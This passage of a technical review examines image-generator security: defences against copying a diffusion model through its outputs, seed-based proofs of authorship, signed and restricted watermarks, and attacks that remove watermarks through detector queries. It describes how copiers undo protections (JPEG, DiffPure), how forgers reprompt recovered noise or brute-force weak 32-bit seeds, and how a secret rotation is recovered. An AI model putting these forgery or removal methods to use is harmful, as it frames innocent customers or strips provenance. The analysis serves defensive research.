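The theorem doesn't explain why the defence worked so well here. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 250 buckets, five times the number of accounts, so the main term of the bound gives the copier no disadvantage. The defence probably worked so well because of how the accounts divided up their requests. If each account spread its 20,000 requests evenly, it made 80 in every bucket. At full strength, all 50 accounts would then have drawn on the same 250 × 80 = 20,000 noise arrays, making the copier's million pictures much less varied than their number suggested.

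A copier could avoid this by giving each account its own subjects. If one account asks only for dogs and another only for ships, their prompts rarely share a bucket, so their pictures are independent again. Diao and colleagues raise this possibility and think the buckets would be hard to work out. They accept that this is no guarantee, and they did not test LADS against a copier who tried to. Since real buckets would group prompts by meaning, a rough guess might be enough.

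LADS also prevents the owner from letting customers choose their own seeds, and researchers who use many accounts to evaluate the model would get less varied pictures. It also works poorly with WIND, because someone with many accounts could collect and average many pictures made from the same noise array.

### Altering the pictures

Two defences, RAPID and Gao and colleagues' WaveGuard, change the pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong things. Both exploit the same encoder sensitivity that Jain and colleagues used for forgery. The changed pictures look nearly the same to a person but produce misleading latents for a copier who trains on latents.

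WaveGuard is a small network that adds a faint pattern $\delta$ to each finished picture $x$. Gao and colleagues trained it to reduce

$$\big\|\mathcal E(x+\delta)-\mathcal E(m)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and $m$ is a fixed black-and-white image. The pattern may change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The typical change was about 1.5% of the full range, and protecting a picture took 0.025 seconds. Style similarity between the private models and the copies fell from 0.830 to 0.640. An older method, Mist, reduced it to 0.460, but it altered the pictures more and needed 20 seconds for each.

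Copiers can clean the pictures before training. Gao and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

| Pictures the copier trains on | Style similarity |
|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.859 |
| Protected | 0.613 |
| Protected, then blurred | 0.688 |
| Protected, then compressed as JPEG | 0.760 |
| Protected, then cleaned with DiffPure | 0.825 |

DiffPure, which regenerates each picture with a diffusion model, undid about 86% of the protection. Heavy JPEG compression, which takes no special skill, undid about 60%. A few clean pictures from elsewhere help the copier less. In another test, the copy was no better with five unprotected pictures out of ten than with none, but its quality nearly recovered with eight.

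RAPID builds the alteration into the service's decoder, so it adds no time per picture. Wang and colleagues retrained the decoder to minimise

$$\lambda_v L_{\text{vis}}-\lambda_z\big\|\mathcal E_s(x_p)-\mathcal E_s(x_r)\big\|_2^2-\lambda_c\,\Delta E\big(\mathcal D_s(\mathcal E_s(x_p)),\,x_r\big)$$

Here $x_r$ is the picture from the old decoder and $x_p$ the one from the new decoder. $\mathcal E_s$ and $\mathcal D_s$ are the encoder and decoder of a public model that a copier might use. The first term penalises visible changes, and Wang and colleagues gave it by far the largest weight. The second rewards a large shift in the latent. The third rewards wrong colours after the public model rebuilds the picture, because some large shifts in the latent had little visible effect. The typical pixel change was 1.5% to 2.1% of the full range.

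The defence lowered the copy's QAlign score in all 16 combinations of model and subject. Wang and colleagues tested countermeasures on animal faces from PixArt-Σ:

| How the copier trains SSD-1B | QAlign | FID |
|---|---|---|
| On unprotected pictures | 3.10 | 60 |
| On protected pictures | 1.59 | 133 |
| After cropping them slightly | 1.87 | 115 |
| After passing them through another autoencoder | 2.39 | 96 |
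| After JPEG compression | 2.59 | 85 |
| After adding random noise | 2.74 | 108 |
| With training that resists small changes in the pictures | 2.31 | 66 |
| On a mixture with only 20% protected pictures | 2.54 | 87 |

No countermeasure fully restored the undefended result, but several recovered more than half of the lost quality. Training designed to resist small changes brought the FID nearly back to normal. Each countermeasure was tested separately, but a copier could combine them. The adaptive attacks Wang and colleagues describe also don't include cleaning with a diffusion model, which did the most damage to WaveGuard.

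This comparison is weak because the undefended copy was already bad. SSD-1B scored higher, at 4.63, before any training, so it is unclear how much RAPID would harm a good copy. When the copier trained all the weights, the undefended copy was slightly better and RAPID had a smaller effect, lowering QAlign from 3.30 to 2.58.

RAPID also depends on guessing which autoencoder the copier will use. Wang and colleagues found that protection designed against one autoencoder worked poorly against a very different one. Training the decoder against several autoencoders at once helped, but their only evidence for this is example pictures. They acknowledge that the method doesn't directly apply to models that work on pixels. Janus-Pro, which breaks pictures into tokens, would be another useful test.

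These defences may also interfere with an initial-noise watermark. The watermark detector starts by encoding the picture, and the defences work by distorting the output of encoders. If the detector's encoder resembles the ones that the defence targets, the owner may recover the initial noise less accurately from genuine pictures.

### Monitoring and terms of service

According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Stability AI have terms that restrict the use of their services or outputs to build competing models. These terms may give a model's owner grounds to act against someone who copies it, but they don't stop anyone from collecting its pictures.

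Providers can also slow down or block accounts that look suspicious, for example because they send many requests, keep a steady pace or work systematically through a wide range of prompts. Anthropic does something similar with its language model Claude Fable 5. When a detector flags a request as an attempt at distillation, a weaker model answers it. Ordinary customers get worse service when the detector is wrong.

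Copiers can make detection difficult by using more accounts, slowing down and mixing in ordinary requests. Collecting the 91,000 examples in ShareGPT-4o-Image through 50 accounts over a month would take about 61 requests per account per day, which might look like normal use by a busy designer. A provider has no queries to monitor when a copier downloads pictures that someone else has collected, such as the public datasets ShareGPT-4o-Image, Echo-4o and Pico-Banana-400K.

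## Can the origin of an image be proved without relying on secret weights?

The origin of an image can be partly proved without secret weights. Someone who generated a picture can prove their claim to it with only the seed and an autoencoder, and the person checking the claim doesn't need the generator's weights. This helps against false credit, where a thief claims somebody else's picture, but does little against false blame, where an attacker makes a harmful picture look like an innocent customer's work. Attackers can cause false blame by reusing recovered noise with a new prompt (reprompting), and the watermarks designed to stop them still depend on secret weights.

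### NoisePrints: proving knowledge of the seed

NoisePrints, which Goren and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, uses the natural resemblance between a finished latent and its initial noise. The creator picks a secret seed $s$, applies a cryptographic hash function $h$, and expands the result into the initial noise $\varepsilon(h(s))$. To claim the picture $x$ later, the creator gives $x$ and $s$ to a verifier. The verifier rebuilds the noise and computes its cosine similarity with the picture's latent:

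$$\phi(x,s)=\frac{\langle \mathcal E(x),\,\varepsilon(h(s))\rangle}{\|\mathcal E(x)\|_2\,\|\varepsilon(h(s))\|_2}$$

The claim succeeds if $\phi$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The verifier needs the encoder $\mathcal E$, but not the denoising network.

An attacker with a good proxy model may recover the noise quite accurately but can't use it to support a false claim. The verifier requires a seed, and finding one that produces that noise would require reversing the hash.

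A thief could also try seeds at random. For a latent with $d$ numbers and a similarity threshold $\tau$, the chance that an unrelated seed passes is at most $e^{-(d-1)\tau^2/2}$. Goren and colleagues set the threshold so that this chance is $2^{-128}$. For Stable Diffusion 2.0 the threshold is 0.102, far below the average similarity of 0.482. All pictures from that model passed, as did 99% of those from SDXL and FLUX.1. Encoding a picture took about 0.04 seconds and the comparison took almost no time, whereas inversion would have taken 3.2 seconds.

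As with WIND, this protection would fail if a developer fed the hash to PyTorch's 32-bit CPU generator. A thief could then try a few billion seeds and find one that passes the check.

On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the verifier recognised over 90% of pictures after common edits that left reasonable image quality. A more effective attack uses a proxy model to estimate the noise, then changes the latent so that it resembles that noise less. NoisePrints resisted this attack better than WIND and Gaussian Shading did. Rotating or cropping a picture also breaks the match, but every picture passed after software realigned it with the original.

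A thief can also pick a new seed and subtly alter a copy of the picture until it matches that seed's noise. The thief and the creator then both have a valid claim. To settle the dispute, the verifier tests each seed against both versions. The creator's seed normally matches both, while the thief's matches only the altered copy. If the thief has also removed the creator's mark from the copy, neither seed matches both versions and the dispute remains unresolved.

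The same method works on real photographs, so a match doesn't prove that a picture came from an AI model. It also doesn't show which model made the picture.

### Keeping the seed secret during the check

Anyone who learns the seed can make the same claim and knows exactly which noise to remove from the picture. Goren and colleagues therefore offer a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the creator prove they know a seed whose noise is similar enough to the picture, without revealing anything else, including the seed.

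Proving this for a whole noise array at once would take too much memory, so the creator cuts an array of about 266,000 numbers into pieces of about 700 numbers each. For each piece, the creator proves that the noise came from the seed and that the piece's contribution to the cosine similarity is correct. The creator also publishes a commitment to each result, which hides the value but prevents anyone from changing it later. A final proof combines the committed values and shows that the total passes the threshold.

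Each piece takes 0.77 seconds to prove and 0.42 seconds to check. With about 380 pieces, that comes to about five minutes for the creator and under three for the verifier, or less if they process pieces in parallel.

The creator can hash public text, such as a name and description, together with the secret. The proof is then valid only for that text, so a thief can't reuse it under another name. But an attacker could still generate a harmful image using text that names someone else, so the name alone is no evidence that the named person made the image.

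### Proof-of-Authorship: regenerating the picture

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, do without a secret. The author computes the seed as

$$u=f_i(m,e,r)$$

where $f_i$ is a standard keyed hash function, HMAC-SHA3, with the author's public identity $i$ as its key. The inputs are the model settings $m$, the encoded prompt $e$ and some random bits $r$, which let the author make different pictures from one prompt. All of these can be public.

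To check a claim, an adjudicator regenerates the picture from these inputs and measures how similar its latent is to the disputed picture's. The adjudicator then generates thousands of pictures with the same prompt and settings but random noise, to estimate the probability of such a close match occurring by chance. A judge might accept the claim if that probability is below $2^{-50}$.

If a thief tries to claim the picture under her own identity, the hash gives her different seeds, so she has to keep trying random bits until she happens to generate a similar enough picture. Lee and colleagues prove that her chance of succeeding within $Q$ tries is at most about $Qp$, where $p$ is the judge's limit. They assume that nobody can steer the hash towards useful outputs faster than by guessing. Reusing the author's noise with a new prompt doesn't help her, because the new prompt also changes the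 seed.

The harder part is estimating a probability as small as $2^{-50}$. Observing such an event directly would take about $2^{50}$ pictures. The adjudicator instead generates about 8,000, fits a curve to their similarity scores and extrapolates. This assumes that high scores become rarer at least exponentially. Lee and colleagues could check the extrapolation only down to $2^{-17}$. At that level, the cautious estimate given to the judge overstated the thief's chances by a factor of 4 to 16, which errs on the safe side.

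The extrapolation could miss a flaw in the random number generator. Lee and colleagues used PyTorch to produce the noise and argue that this generator need not be cryptographically secure. But if an implementation used the 32-bit CPU version, a thief could try about four billion inputs and find random bits that produce exactly the author's noise. With the original prompt, she could then generate the same picture and have an equally good claim to it. Each try would succeed with probability $2^{-32}$, which is about 260,000 times the judge's limit. Testing 8,000 pictures would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

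The ordinary tests used 100 prompts for each of two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and altered the pictures with noise, JPEG compression and small geometric changes. At the strictest threshold, the simulated judge rejected only one genuine picture, which had been heavily compressed, and it accepted no unrelated picture at any threshold. Regenerating a picture with a diffusion model never hid its origin. For the geometric changes, the researchers assumed that the judge knew exactly how to undo them.

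The adjudicator also needs the original model. Lee and colleagues suggest giving a trusted adjudicator confidential access if the model's weights are private, but then the public can't repeat the check.

Because the scheme uses no secrets, anyone can enter another person's public identity into the hash and generate a harmful picture that passes as that person's work. The security theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only forgers who claim a picture under a different identity from the author's. A separate signature from the author could prevent this.

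### The case against NoisePrints

Lee and colleagues criticise NoisePrints for depending on a secret that could leak. This is a weakness, although the zero-knowledge proof lets creators make claims without revealing the seed. Lee and colleagues also say that competing claims need timestamps, because anyone can generate a secret that corresponds to a candidate noise array. The hash prevents this when the noise is chosen first. A thief can still choose a seed first and alter the picture to match, but the dispute test can expose that without timestamps unless the thief has also removed the creator's mark.

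Their strongest objection is that no theorem guarantees enough resemblance between a picture and its noise. This matters in practice, as the plain logos that fell below the threshold show. Proof-of-Authorship avoids the problem by comparing the disputed picture with a regenerated copy. It is also harder to fool with a subtly altered photograph, since anyone can see that the regenerated picture looks different. However, the adjudicator needs the full model and thousands of generated pictures, while a NoisePrints verifier encodes only one picture.

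### Gaussian Shading++: signing the message

Gaussian Shading++ makes inversion public so that any third party can trace a picture to a customer. It relies on the owner's digital signature to resist forgery. Its 256-bit message contains a 32-bit customer ID and a 224-bit signature made with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme.

The signature doesn't prevent attackers from copying signed noise. The owner has to write the signature into the noise before the picture exists, so it covers the ID but not the picture, and it stays valid if someone reuses the noise with another prompt.

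Ordinary Gaussian Shading accepts a message even if forgery has changed some of its bits, but a single wrong bit makes a signature invalid. If each of the message's 256 bits had an independent 99% chance of staying correct, all of them would be correct only about 8% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the owner's model. The attacker recovered the noise through the public inversion, then used one of five proxy models to generate harmful pictures from it.

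| Model used to generate the forgery | Forgeries accepted without signature | With signature |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 89.4% | 48.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 88.6% | 36.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 94.1% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 94.4% | 83.9% |
| SDXL | 0% | 0% |

The signature helped much less when the attacker's model closely resembled the owner's. The SDXL result is also less reassuring than it looks, because this attacker inverted with the owner's model and generated with SDXL, so differences between the two models' latents didn't cancel out. Müller and colleagues used one proxy model for both steps and forged marks between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL almost every time, although in their test SDXL was the owner's model.

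Requiring a perfect message also makes genuine marks fragile. After JPEG compression, 97% of pictures were traced correctly without the signature, compared with 72% with it. After blurring, the shares were 98% without it and 16% with it.

The signature may also be too short. A standard ECDSA signature contains two numbers of equal length, which leaves 112 bits for each. The best general attack on a key of that size takes about $2^{56}$ steps, which is too few to protect a key meant to be used for years.

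Yang and colleagues acknowledge that similar proxy models remain a threat and advise owners to protect their weights. To do that, an owner would have to offer inversion as a service, because software that inverts images locally would give away the weights. Signing the prompt along with the ID might expose forgeries that show a different subject, but the verifier would need to know the original prompt.

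### CSGuard: restricting the latent

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, add a secret that an owner can replace without retraining the model. Each customer gets a secret matrix $A$ in addition to a Gaussian Shading key. At a chosen step during generation, the generator records $y=A\hat z_0$, where $\hat z_0$ is its current estimate of the finished latent. At each later step, it makes the smallest change to the new estimate that restores this value:

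$$\hat z_0'=\hat z_0-A^\top(AA^\top)^{-1}(A\hat z_0-y)$$

For example, if the latent had only two numbers and $A$ were $(1\;\;1)$, this would make their sum equal $y$. With $y=5$, an estimate of $(3,1)$ would become $(3.5,1.5)$.

The owner applies the same restriction when inverting the picture. An attacker without $A$ can't do this, which is meant to prevent a valid inversion and make reprompting fail. Lai and colleagues report that CSGuard reduced reprompting's success rate from 100% to 28.12%, while the owner still detected every genuine picture.

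That is a large improvement, but 28% is still high. If attempts were independent, an attacker who published ten forgeries would have a 96% chance of at least one passing. The threat model also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the owner's model or the details of the watermark, so the main result doesn't show that the matrix would be enough protection if the weights leaked.

The four designs compare as follows:

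| Design | What must stay secret | Who can check | Forgery it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisePrints | Seed | Anyone with the encoder and either the seed or a proof | False credit | Plain pictures may not match their noise |
| Proof-of-Authorship | Nothing | Anyone with the original model | False credit | Anyone can use another person's identity |
| Gaussian Shading++ | Signing key and, in practice, the weights | Anyone who can invert the picture | False blame | Copied noise contains a valid signature |
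| CSGuard | Matrix, customer's key and weights | The owner | False blame | Over a quarter of forgeries still passed |

### What detector queries reveal

A public detector can leak information even if it outputs only yes or no. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, October 2026) examines how attackers could use those outputs to remove a watermark. It doesn't cover forgery.

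If a watermark stores its message in the signs of the noise values, an attacker can damage it efficiently by changing the values closest to zero, which flip sign most easily. An earlier defence multiplies the noise by a secret rotation matrix, so the attacker doesn't know which directions matter.

Lee and Chang show that an attacker can recover this matrix by querying the detector. The attacker adds many random disturbances to marked noise and keeps those that make the detector classify the noise as unmarked. These disturbances tend to be larger in the directions the detector relies on, so a statistical method can separate those directions. For noise of the size used by Stable Diffusion 2.1, the attack used about 268 million queries and took 23 hours on five GPUs. The recovered directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.99 with the true ones, depending on how many errors the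 detector tolerated.

This attack would be much harder against a real service. Even 1,000 accounts making 1,000 checks a day each would need about nine months to complete the queries. The experiment also tested noise arrays directly, while a public detector takes pictures. But the attacker would need to recover the matrix only once, and could then remove marks with little further work.

In the new scheme, each picture gets its own rotation in addition to the long-term secret one. Half of the message encodes a random number and is protected by the long-term rotation. The detector uses that number to reconstruct the picture's own rotation and read the other half. This other half tolerates fewer errors, so it almost always fails first. The detector's outputs therefore reveal information about a rotation the owner won't use again, and almost nothing about the long-term one. When Lee and Chang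 tried their attack on this scheme, the directions they recovered had a similarity of at most 0.01 with the true ones.

Their security theorem compares an attacker with someone who just adds random noise. If the attacker may change the initial noise by a total length of at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds with }\epsilon]\le\Pr[\text{random noise succeeds with }\sqrt2\,\epsilon]+\text{a negligible amount}$$

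The factor $\sqrt2$ accounts for an attacker who learns how the space divides into the two halves, but not the important directions within each. Such an attacker can put the whole change into one half. Random noise spreads evenly over both, so its total length must be $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$ to reach $\epsilon$ in each half.

The theorem assumes the attacker sends all the queries in one batch, before receiving the picture whose mark they want to remove, so it doesn't cover someone who keeps editing that picture until the detector no longer detects the mark. Lee and Chang also describe how choosing each query based on earlier answers might reveal the long-term rotation. They leave a provable defence to future work, but note that limiting each account's queries would slow such an attacker.

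### Key-controlled inversion with public weights

Zhang and colleagues designed key-controlled inversion for models whose weights are public. It encrypts a picture by turning it into noise that only someone with the right key can turn back into the picture. It is not a watermark and doesn't prove who made the picture.

The method uses the exactly reversible sampler O-BELM and adds a key-dependent disturbance $\delta_i$ to the network's output at each inversion step:

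$$z_{i+1}=\frac{z_{i-1}-b_i z_i-d_i\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_i,i)+\delta_i\big)}{a_i}$$

Someone with the key can recreate every $\delta_i$ and recover the picture, apart from rounding errors. With a wrong key, errors grow from step to step and the result is unrecognisable.

Zhang and colleagues claim IND-CPA security, a standard form of security for encryption. An attacker chooses two pictures, receives an encrypted version of one, and should do little better than guessing when trying to tell which it is. Their proof relies on assumptions about diffusion models as well as on a secure random number generator.

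One assumption behind this encryption method is that inverting a picture without the extra disturbance already gives nearly ordinary random noise. Staniszewski and colleagues found a faint imprint of the picture in inverted noise, though they did not test this method. Another assumption is that errors grow exponentially after a certain step. The evidence for this comes from experiments, because the cited theorem guarantees only that each step adds its own error to the total.

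Large errors with a wrong key also wouldn't prove IND-CPA security. They can make a picture unrecognisable to a person while leaving a statistical trace that identifies it. The seed search by Mächtle and colleagues, for example, relied on a very faint trace. Someone who only wants to keep a picture private can encrypt the file with an ordinary cipher such as ChaCha20, which avoids these assumptions about diffusion models.
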